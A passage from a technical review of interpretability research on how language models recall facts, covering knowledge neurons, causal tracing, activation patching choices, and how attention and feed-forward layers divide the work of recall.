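| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 0.07% → 0.03% | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 3.6% → 2.6% | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 0.04% → 0.02% | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | 1.7% → 0.7% | +10.1% |

The damage is fairly specific to the erased relation, which is evidence that the neurons play some role particular to it. But the perplexities were already very high before the edit. BERT typically gave the correct birthplace a probability of less than one in a thousand, so for most people in the dataset there was probably little knowledge to erase. Because perplexity is a geometric average, it can be high even when the model knows a minority of the facts well, and an analysis of only those facts would be more convincing.

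This problem may extend beyond the erasure experiment. Dai and colleagues sampled facts that the model had learned for the update experiment, but they don't describe doing so when they computed attribution scores or switched neurons off. The attribution formula works for any target word, including one that BERT would never predict. If BERT doesn't know a person's birthplace, the formula still returns the neurons that most raise the correct answer's tiny probability.

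The selected neurons may also not be the only ones that matter. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined small sets of neurons that predict whether a model will answer a question wrongly. Switching off nine of them in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small but statistically significant effect. However, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected across three datasets were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection, and the selection changed considerably when they resampled the data. They selected neurons with a sparse classifier, which tends to pick one of several correlated neurons arbitrarily. Attribution scores don't have that flaw, but a strict cut-off can also leave out neurons that function much like the selected ones.

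### What survives paraphrasing

The paraphrase filter is supposed to turn influence on a prompt into evidence about a fact. Dai and colleagues reason that different prompts for a fact share the neurons that express it. If the prompts are diverse enough, neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words will vary from prompt to prompt, and the filter should remove them.

The reasoning is sound for anything that varies with the wording. But paraphrases of a question about Ireland's capital have more in common than the fact. They all mention Ireland, they all call for a city, and they all have "Dublin" as the correct answer. It's even hard to ask the question without the word "capital". The filter keeps neurons that respond to any of these:

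| What the neuron responds to or promotes | Passes the filter? | Other facts that should share it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A phrase that only a few of the prompts contain | No | |
| The subject, Ireland | Yes | Ireland's official language |
| The relation or the type of answer | Yes | France's capital |
| The word "Dublin" | Yes | Oscar Wilde's birthplace |
| Ireland's capital specifically | Yes | None |

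Comparing the neurons selected for different facts can distinguish these cases, and the overlap figures partly do so. Two facts with different relations share only 0.09 neurons on average, so few of the selected neurons can be ones that help with almost any answer, although Niu and colleagues later used the same method to find neurons for grammar. Two facts with the same relation share an average of 1.23 of about four neurons. Some of these shared neurons probably respond to the relation or the type of answer. Others may promote the answer itself, since facts with the same relation often have the same answer, such as "Asia" for both Kuwait and Japan.

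The figure of 0.09, or about one shared neuron for every eleven pairs of facts, is much less informative about neurons that promote a particular word. Most pairs with different relations also have different answers, so neurons for answer words would rarely show up in this average even if they were common. To detect them, researchers would need to compare facts with different relations and the same answer, such as Ireland's capital and Wilde's birthplace.

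Dai and colleagues also tested the knowledge neurons on text from the web. For each fact, they collected up to ten passages containing both the subject and the answer, and masked the answer. One control used passages found by searching for the subject alone, with random words masked. The other used randomly sampled prompts. The average activation of the knowledge neurons was 0.485 on the passages containing both subject and answer, 0.019 on the passages found by subject alone, and −0.018 on the random prompts.

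This shows that the neurons respond to wordings outside ParaRel. It also makes it unlikely that they respond only to the subject, because the first control contained the subject too. But the masked word is "Dublin" in one kind of passage and could be any word in the other, so a neuron that promotes "Dublin" wherever it fits would produce the same result even if it had no connection to Ireland. A better control would mask "Dublin" in passages that don't mention Ireland.

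A few published examples count against the simplest version of this explanation. The two neurons for Ireland's capital were most active, at 6.36 and 5.77, on two passages that described Dublin as the "capital and largest city" of Ireland. They were nearly inactive, at 1.27 and −0.30, on two passages that named both places without stating the relation, such as one about enjoying the "Dublin experience". The mask hid "Dublin" in all four passages, so the neurons don't respond every time it is the missing word. However, BERT may not have expected "Dublin" in the vaguer passages, in which case a neuron that promotes the word would be inactive there too. These passages are also the extremes of activation for one fact, and Dai and colleagues published such examples for only two others.

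Some neurons in newer models promote one word across unrelated facts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both for who wrote the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. If it does so under most wordings, a paraphrase filter could keep it for both facts even though it stores neither.

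The method is probably biased towards such neurons, because it is applied at the position where the model is about to produce the answer, and most of the neurons it finds are near the output. If another part of the network retrieves Ireland's capital at the word "Ireland", the method misses the neurons there. Other attribution methods have a similar bias. According to *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, most "static" methods, which need less computation, identify only neurons that contribute directly to the final prediction and miss the earlier neurons that activate them. *ACE* (2025) found that in Qwen3-8B, the neurons with the highest importance scores corresponded to meaningful vocabulary tokens, while those with low scores usually had no clear meaning.

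The paraphrase filter can't distinguish neurons for answer words from neurons that hold facts, and the other checks do so only weakly. This doesn't prove that BERT's knowledge neurons are mostly neurons for answer words.

### High scores without the fact

For GPT models, which have no masked position, the open-source package *knowledge neurons* scores neurons at the last token of the prompt. This may change what the method finds, because many words other than the answer can follow the prompt in ordinary text.

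In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied integrated gradients to the last of GPT-2 Small's 12 feed-forward layers and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, even though the prompts had answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, barely moved for two and fell for one.

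According to Balogh, these neurons push the prediction towards function words such as "the" and "in". Removing them leaves more probability for the answer, which attention has already brought into the residual stream. On this account, the neurons are "routing infrastructure" that affects whether the model outputs a fact but doesn't contain the fact itself.

In a larger set of 160 prompts, the unmodified model ranked "Paris" only fifth for a prompt ending in "France is", which fits this account. "The capital of France is" can also continue with "the" or "a", so a neuron that promotes function words promotes competitors to the answer in every such prompt. It can have a large effect on the probability of "Paris" without any connection to France.

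The result is weaker evidence against Dai and colleagues' conclusions because Balogh did not repeat their full procedure. Balogh mentions no paraphrases, so the top 20 neurons are closer to the unfiltered neurons from a single prompt. Filtering by paraphrase might not have helped, though, because a neuron that ranks highly for Paris, Jupiter and Au will probably also rank highly for two wordings of the same question. Comparing different facts reveals such neurons, and in BERT that comparison gave an overlap of only 0.09.

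The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because turning off a neuron with a high positive score should lower the answer's probability. Balogh doesn't specify whether the ranking used the scores themselves or their absolute values. If it used absolute values, the top 20 would include neurons that make the answer less likely, which Dai and colleagues' threshold excludes. Alternatively, turning off 20 neurons together may have a different effect than their individual scores suggest.

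The experiment covers only one layer of GPT-2 Small, which might recall facts in earlier feed-forward layers. Balogh also leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts. The experiment does show that a neuron can rank highly on attribution for many different facts while favouring words that are not the correct answer for any of them.

### Neurons or learned features

Results may also be weak or ambiguous because single neurons are the wrong unit to study. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that this is inevitable for facts because a model learns more of them than it has neurons. They also cite evidence that different queries about the same fact can activate different knowledge neurons.

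Chen and colleagues propose using the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of knowledge neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a pattern across many neurons. They compared features with knowledge neurons on ParaRel facts in two Gemma 2 models by switching off the selected units and measuring the relative fall in the answer's probability. To score interpretability, they had another language model describe each unit and predict its activation on new examples, then correlated the predictions with the actual activations.

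| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Fall in the answer's probability | Interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 45% | 0.18 |
| Features of feed-forward activations | 73% | 0.58 |
| Features of the residual stream after the feed-forward layer | 85% | 0.63 |

Chen and colleagues switch off neurons and features in different ways, so the effects aren't directly comparable. They set a neuron's activation to zero and leave the rest of the layer alone, but they switch off a feature by replacing the whole activation vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus that feature. The reconstruction is imperfect, so some of the fall in the answer's probability may come from its errors. They could separate this effect from that of removing the feature by also measuring the probability with the full reconstruction.

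The strongest result, 85%, also provides little evidence about feed-forward storage, because a feature of the residual stream may come from attention. It is fairer to compare neurons with features of the feed-forward activations.

Features did have an advantage when questions were reworded. Chen and colleagues trained the models on invented private data and then tried to erase it by changing feed-forward weights. After the feature-based edit, the models failed to answer about 70% of rephrased questions about the data, compared with about 25% after the neuron-based edit. Rephrasing the questions could therefore still recover much of the data that the neuron-based edit seemed to erase.

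Several studies from 2026 argue, on the contrary, that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function when each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata bases this figure on preliminary audits and calls the wider argument a working hypothesis.

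A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests parts of it more systematically on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, although some were polysemantic. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

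A neuron with one main job is easier to study, but that job may not be storing a fact. The neuron that makes the output "John" more likely does not itself connect John to the fourth Gospel as its author. That connection must be in whatever activates the neuron for that prompt, which may include attention and many other neurons.

Shone and Dunlap reach a similar view of facts in general. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer, so most neurons can be interpreted individually. But making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If BERT works the same way, a procedure that returns two to five neurons per fact will miss most of the neurons involved. That would also explain why switching off the selected neurons lowers the answer's probability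 by only 29% on average.

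## Causal tracing of single facts

Attribution scores at the position where a model gives its answer can miss earlier steps of recall. Meng and colleagues looked for those steps in GPT models using causal tracing. They damaged the model's information about the subject of a prompt, which usually made it fail to give the right answer, and then repaired one internal state at a time to see which repairs brought the answer back. Repairs at the last token of the subject's name worked well, and feed-forward layers accounted for most of the effect there. They took this as evidence that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject.

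### Three runs of the same prompt

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", with the answer "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers save its internal states at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The rest of the prompt is intact, so the model can still tell that it needs the name of a city, but it has lost much of the information about which building the prompt mentions.
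3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace one state, such as the vector at "Needle" after layer 15, with its value from the clean run. The later layers then work with a mixture of clean and noisy states.

If P is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, the two quantities of interest are

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 when the researchers restore the vector at "Needle". The total effect is 0.55 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so restoring this one vector recovers about 55% (0.30/0.55) of the probability lost to the noise.

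The restored state can be the whole residual stream vector at a token or the output of a single attention or feed-forward block. Meng and colleagues compared the two kinds of block to try to tell which one recalls the fact.

### Results in GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. To find facts it had learned, Meng and colleagues had it continue sentences from CounterFact, their dataset for testing edits, and kept those in which it named the right object before any other capitalised word. They used the text up to the object as the prompt and sampled 1,000 of these prompts. The probability of the right object averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

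The table shows the main indirect effects, in percentage points. The last column divides each by the total effect.

| What they restored | Where | Indirect effect | Share of total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream, one layer | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Feed-forward outputs, ten layers | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
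| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

The 8.7 figure is from the paper's main text. The appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for what seems to be the same state, which would make the effect about 6.5. Each row comes from a separate set of runs and the effects overlap, so the shares don't have to add up to 100%.

Restoration works well in two places. One is the "late site", at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, where attention has the larger effect. This is expected because the model's prediction is computed from that position, so restoring the final-layer vector there brings back the clean prediction by construction. The other is the "early site", at the last subject token in the middle layers, which was the new finding. By layer 15, restoring the vector at "Needle" recovers almost half of the lost probability,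 even though the model answers several tokens later.

Individual prompts varied a good deal around these averages. When Meng and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each prompt, restoring one vector at the last subject token raised the answer's probability to 19.5% on average. For some prompts, the most important token wasn't the last one in the subject. "Windows" mattered most in a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, and "Mitsubishi" in one about where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters. In a prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", which suggests that the model may have guessed a French city from the title.

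### Cutting out the feed-forward layers

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the early site depends on feed-forward computation. They restored the residual stream vector at a subject token, as before, but held that token's feed-forward outputs at their values from the corrupted run, so the restored vector could no longer change them.

This intervention on the feed-forward layers removed most of the effect of restoring vectors in the lowest layers, but made little difference for vectors higher up. The answer must therefore depend on something that happens in the feed-forward layers in between. The same intervention on the attention blocks did not produce this change.

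This is better evidence than the table for the role of feed-forward layers, because it tests what happens when their normal computation is blocked. But freezing the layers' outputs doesn't cleanly remove their contribution, because those outputs were computed from a noisy subject and may contain misleading information about some other subject. That interference could cause part of the loss.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network receive a representation of the subject and add memorised properties of that subject. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies this information to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

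### What a restored state shows

Restoring clean states in a corrupted run shows which states are sufficient to bring the answer back. Putting corrupted states into a clean run shows which are necessary. Both are forms of activation patching, which replaces states from one run with states from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither result implies the other. If two layers can each supply "Seattle", restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one does not remove it. If the answer depends on both layers, restoring only one does not bring it back.

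The second case complicates the comparison between attention and feed-forward layers. To identify the Space Needle, the model must combine "Space" and "Needle", and only attention can bring information about "Space" to the position of "Needle". Restoring just the attention output leaves the noise on "Needle", so the model may still be unable to identify the building. Restoring feed-forward outputs from later layers can work because, in the clean run, those layers had already received information about both words.

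Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", but restoring the head does not, even though the circuit needs the head. For the same reason, an effect of 6.6 points for feed-forward layers and 1.6 for attention at the last subject token doesn't show that attention contributes little there.

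More fundamentally, causal tracing doesn't reveal what information a state contains. The feed-forward layers at "Needle" might add the fact that the building is in Seattle. Or they might only combine two ordinary words into a representation of a particular building, and a later part of the network might retrieve the city. In either case, restoring their outputs would bring back "Seattle", and preventing them from responding would block it. The vector at layer 15 might likewise contain a fact that an earlier layer retrieved.

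As an extreme example, restoring the input vectors of all the subject's tokens would undo the noise, so the indirect effect would equal the total effect, even though those vectors only identify the subject's words.

Causal tracing therefore supports a claim about influence, namely that certain states contain enough information about the subject to restore the answer to the tested prompt, and that feed-forward layers help produce those states. Meng and colleagues treated storage in those layers as a further hypothesis and tested it by editing weights with ROME.

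### Noise or a different subject

The experiment involves several technical choices. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much three of them affect the results, mostly using GPT-2 XL.

Causal tracing results depend on how researchers corrupt the subject. They can add noise or swap in another subject of the same kind. Zhang and Nanda made 145 pairs of prompts for swapping, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", with the same number of tokens in both. They then restored feed-forward outputs at the last subject token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with a swap. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

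One possible reason is that noise creates inputs unlike the model's training data. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence of this in a different task, completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". In GPT-2 Small, certain attention heads copy the answer from earlier in the sentence. They normally direct 58% of their attention to "Mary". When noise was added to the second "John", they directed 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring the outputs of the heads that guide them fully recovered the model's preference for "Mary" after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise apparently disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing information.

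Another likely reason is that the two methods measure different things. Noise removes nearly everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a landmark. A swap to Kinkakuji Temple changes only which landmark the prompt names. Feed-forward layers that add "this is a landmark" will therefore have an effect with noise but not with a swap. The swap is the better control for finding where the model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

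The noise results aren't necessarily exaggerated, though, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim they are. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the swap gave peaks up to four times as sharp as those from noise.

The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors and averaged over ten random draws per prompt. With noise a third as large, the model mostly kept its answer, so there was very little to restore. Their pattern held under other changes, including a different noise distribution and additional noise on the token after the subject.

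### Probability or logit difference

The next choice is whether to measure recovery by the probability of "Paris" or by the logit difference. A model gives every token a score, called the logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of a specific wrong answer, such as "Kyoto". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Paris" to that of "Kyoto".

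Each block adds to the residual stream, so its contribution to the logits is also roughly additive. Probabilities exaggerate the differences between contributions. Suppose "Paris" starts at 2%, one restoration adds 2 to its logit and another adds 1, with all other logits unchanged. The first raises the probability by 11.1 points to 13.1%, and the second raises it by 3.3 points to 5.3%. The first restoration has twice the effect on the logit but more than three times the effect on the probability.

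Zhang and Nanda measured how this affects the apparent location of recall. They restored feed-forward outputs at every token and divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Different subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

The last subject token clearly stands out when effects are measured by probability. When they are measured by logit difference, it is only slightly ahead with a swap (1.22) and behind with noise (0.77). The noise result deserves less weight because a noisy subject has no answer of its own, so Zhang and Nanda had to use the wrong answer from the paired prompt. Even so, the claim that recall happens specifically at the last subject token depends heavily on the choice of measure.

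Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference as a measure. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted model often favours the wrong answer, so a restoration that merely disrupts the model can lower that answer's logit and look like recovery. They advise computing several measures and checking where the results differ.

### One layer or ten

The feed-forward figures in the GPT-2 XL table come from restoring ten consecutive layers at once. Meng and colleagues did this because restoring a single attention or feed-forward block generally had a negligible effect, which they took to mean that information builds up over several layers.

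Restoring several layers together could have a larger effect simply because it adds up several small effects. To check, Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward layers one at a time, summed the effects of neighbouring layers and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. The peak joint effect was 1.40 times the peak summed effect for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

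They suggest two explanations for the higher peak. Restoring a run of layers may stop corrupted information from passing between them, which restoring one layer can't do. Or the layers may jointly perform a step that none of them can perform alone. The second would be a real feature of how the model recalls facts, so the higher peak isn't necessarily an error. But the result applies to the whole group of layers, even though Meng and colleagues plotted it at the middle one.

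The ten layers also contain 64,000 feed-forward neurons (6,400 each), about a fifth of the total in GPT-2 XL. By comparison, Dai and colleagues' attribution method selected two to five neurons per fact in BERT. Causal tracing therefore gives a far coarser location, although both methods are often described as locating a fact in feed-forward layers.

The early site remains under all of these alternatives. The residual stream result involves only one layer, so it doesn't depend on the ten-layer window, and the test with frozen feed-forward outputs is separate evidence that the feed-forward layers matter. However, the alternatives weaken the claim that recall is concentrated in a few middle feed-forward layers at exactly one token.

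### Whether other models show the same pattern

Meng and colleagues found an early feed-forward site in GPT-2 models with at least 334 million parameters, in GPT-J, and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. However, attention in the first layers at the last subject token was more important in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. They say attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts in those two models. They also suggest that models with fewer layers may have to gather the subject's name in one or two layers.

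Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, using 100 correctly completed CounterFact prompts for each. In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early feed-forward outputs at the last subject token generally had the larger effect. The Qwen2.5 models differed in that early attention had a strong effect. The DeepSeek-R1 models built on Qwen also differed in this way, while the one built on LLaMA resembled LLaMA. The pattern therefore seems to come from the base model and to survive further training.

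Choe and colleagues conclude that early attention contributes more to recall than feed-forward layers in Qwen-based models. Their own second test doesn't support this. They took the layers in which the effects were most concentrated and held their outputs at the corrupted values, much as Meng and colleagues had done. The table shows how far the average indirect effect fell:

| Model | Attention frozen | Feed-forward layers frozen |
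| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, attention matters least in the two Qwen-based models and most in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues think the test underestimates attention because information can take other routes around a frozen attention block. In a third experiment, they therefore zeroed the outputs of five consecutive attention or feed-forward blocks at the last subject token. They then counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the small Qwen-based models, removing early attention substantially reduced this number.

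The third experiment doesn't settle the matter either. If early attention helps the model identify the subject the tokens refer to, removing it should reduce all subject-related words, whether or not attention stores facts. The results also don't consistently follow model family. Removing early attention had the clearer effect in LLaMA-3.2-3B as well, both kinds of block mattered in the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen, and the 7-billion-parameter one gave inconsistent results.

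The results of the first two tests could be consistent if early attention gathers the parts of a name and feed-forward layers then process the result. Restoring attention would help by supplying the name, while freezing it after the name was complete would do little harm. However, Choe and colleagues found evidence against this account, at least in its simple form. They repeated the first test on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, which have no parts to gather, and early attention still had a strong effect in the Qwen-based models. They also compared feed-forward width, the number of attention heads, the type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the difference between model families.

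Other work also casts doubt on the claim that attention outweighs feed-forward layers in Qwen. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as baselines for a study of diffusion models. They divided each indirect effect by the total effect for that fact to compare models with different starting probabilities. Both baselines had an early site that was mainly feed-forward, and Qwen had a secondary contribution from early attention. The diffusion models had a weaker version of this early site. Choe and colleagues' appendix also describes feed-forward layers and attention as working together at the early site in the Qwen family. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), which used a faster approximation to patching, found both kinds of block active across the subject's tokens in every language model it tested.

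The early site and some contribution from feed-forward layers are thus fairly general across models. The size of attention's contribution at that site varies between models and between tests of the same model. The evidence suggests that attention plays a larger role in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, but not that Qwen recalls facts without its feed-forward layers.

### Models with many experts

Some newer models replace the single feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts and adds up their outputs. Restoring the whole block's output doesn't show which expert was responsible. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) investigates this problem in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, and Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8.

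They added noise to the subject, restored expert outputs and measured the logit difference between the right answer and CounterFact's false one. For each model, they chose a layer and an expert using 128 prompts and tested that choice on 128 others. Using separate prompts is a useful precaution because the best of thousands of candidates will look good on the prompts used to choose it, even if it has no special role.

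In Qwen3, restoring the whole expert block in layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90, making the right answer about 2.5 times more likely relative to the false one. A single expert accounted for 51.4% of this increase. Using the same expert's output from a prompt about a different fact instead had almost no effect (−0.03), so the expert's output must contain something specific to the prompt. However, restoring this expert's output never made the right answer the model's top prediction.

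In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other expert active on the same prompt. The two selected experts did better together than other pairs from the same layer, so the effect came from the combination. Two models can therefore show similar results for a whole block when the effect comes from one prominent expert in one model and from a group of experts in the other.

The Qwen3 expert probably doesn't store just a few particular facts. The router selected it for 116 of the 128 test prompts, which covered many relations. Its effect was large for facts about places and citizenship and close to zero for musical genres, though there were at most 12 prompts per relation. These results are consistent with an expert that helps produce the names of countries and cities, regardless of where the model retrieved them.

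Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, so their results provide no evidence about the early site in these models. The researchers also state that their method doesn't identify where knowledge is stored.

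## How attention and feed-forward layers share the work of recall

Causal tracing found an early site at the subject and a late site at the end of the prompt, but it doesn't show what information those sites contain or how it gets from one to the other. To find out, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the computation through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. (Mor Geva also led the earlier study of feed-forward layers as key-value memories.) They divide recall into three steps. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple", these are:

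1. Subject enrichment. At the last token of "Beats Music", early feed-forward layers add many things associated with the company.
2. Relation propagation. Attention brings information about "is owned by" to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attribute extraction. In the upper layers, attention takes the requested attribute, "Apple", from the enriched subject vector to the last token.

On this account, feed-forward layers do most of the retrieval and attention does most of the selection.

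### Blocking attention

Only attention moves information between positions, so researchers can find out when information arrives by blocking attention. Each head in an attention block gives every available position a weight that determines how much information the head takes from that position. Geva and colleagues zeroed the weights from the last token to chosen earlier tokens over nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model had completed correctly and measured the relative fall in the answer's probability.

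Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking all the other tokens, treated as the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect came in earlier layers. The order was the same whether the subject came first in the prompt or later.

Part of the 60% fall comes from blocking the first token of the prompt, which in many prompts belongs to the subject. GPT models depend heavily on the first token of any text, whatever that token is. When the researchers left it unblocked, the largest fall for the subject was 40%. They also selected prompts by the model's answer alone, so some of the answers may be guesses. A later study reran the blocking tests on prompts sorted by the likely reason for the answer.

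*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) confirmed this order in four newer models with a different method, transplanting the vector at the last token from one prompt into another. If a vector from a prompt about France's language makes the model answer "French" to a prompt about France's capital, that vector already determines the relation. If a vector from a prompt about Japan's capital makes the model answer "Tokyo" to the same France prompt, the vector determines the specific answer. The relation took effect 10 to 16 layers before the answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the relation took effect at layer 6 of 28 and the answer at layer 18.

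In a control that strengthens this result, Agarwal transplanted vectors from prompts about Japan's language into prompts about France's capital. At the most effective middle layer of each model, 79% to 86% of such transplants produced the equivalent of "French", and at most 11% produced the equivalent of "Japanese". The vector at that layer therefore encodes that the answer should be a language, but not yet which one.

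Transplanting the vector at the country's own token worked in 90% to 100% of cases in the early and middle layers. Agarwal concludes that the knowledge is present in the early layers but isn't routed until the late ones. The evidence that it is present early is weak, because a transplant in the lowest layers is almost the same as replacing "France" with "Japan" in the prompt.

### Reading the subject's vector

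To see what the subject's vector contains, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the output matrix and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For Iron Man, at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark". They calculated the "attributes rate", the share of the 50 tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This rate rose from about 4% for the average of the subject's input vectors to almost 50% in later layers.

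Next, they zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive blocks at the last subject token. Zeroing early feed-forward layers lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, but zeroing attention lowered it by less than 30%.

This is the study's main evidence that feed-forward layers supply the facts, but the attributes rate counts related words, which aren't necessarily facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The rate could also have fallen because these layers only help to identify the subject, which is the same alternative explanation as for the causal tracing results.

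### Facts in the attention heads

Geva and colleagues read the outputs of attention blocks at the last token in the same way, and counted an extraction whenever a block's top token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block extracted the answer for 68.2% of prompts, and at least one feed-forward layer did for 31.3%. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% and 41%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the rate for GPT-2 XL's attention blocks to 30.2%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject vector, so these blocks do more than copy that vector's top-ranked word.

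Some of the heads seem to store facts. Each head multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, so researchers can check which words the matrix links to a given token. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among some head's ten strongest links from one of the subject's tokens. One head links "iPod" to "Apple", and another links "Dublin" to "Irish". The check is approximate because it uses the tokens' input vectors, while the heads normally receive enriched ones. It is still direct evidence from the weights against the view that only feed-forward layers hold such associations.

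### Adding up partial answers

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that several components each promote a range of words, and the right answer gets the highest total. This process is cruder than the one the three steps suggest, in which attention picks out exactly the attribute that the prompt asks for. The study mainly used Pythia-2.8b, with 106 prompts covering ten relations.

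To measure these contributions, they multiplied each component's output by the output matrix, which gives roughly the amount that it adds to each token's logit. For attention heads, they also split this amount by the token that the head read from. They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read from the subject and promote things associated with it, even if the prompt asks for something else. One of them promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
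- Relation heads read from the relation and promote answers of the right type, largely regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both, and tend to favour the correct answer.
- Feed-forward layers at the last token promote answers of the right type without favouring the correct one. For "England has the capital city of", their top tokens included "Budapest", "Oslo" and "Belfast".

Across the whole dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27%, and feed-forward layers 30%. These shares leave out some components that lower the logit.

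Chughtai and colleagues then removed each kind of contribution in turn and measured the loss, which is normally the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. The table converts their results for the ten prompts about capitals into typical (geometric mean) probabilities:

| Removed | Typical probability of the right capital |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 24% |
| Subject heads | 9% |
| Mixed heads | 7% |
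| Relation heads | 1.3% |
| Feed-forward layers at the last token | 1.1% |

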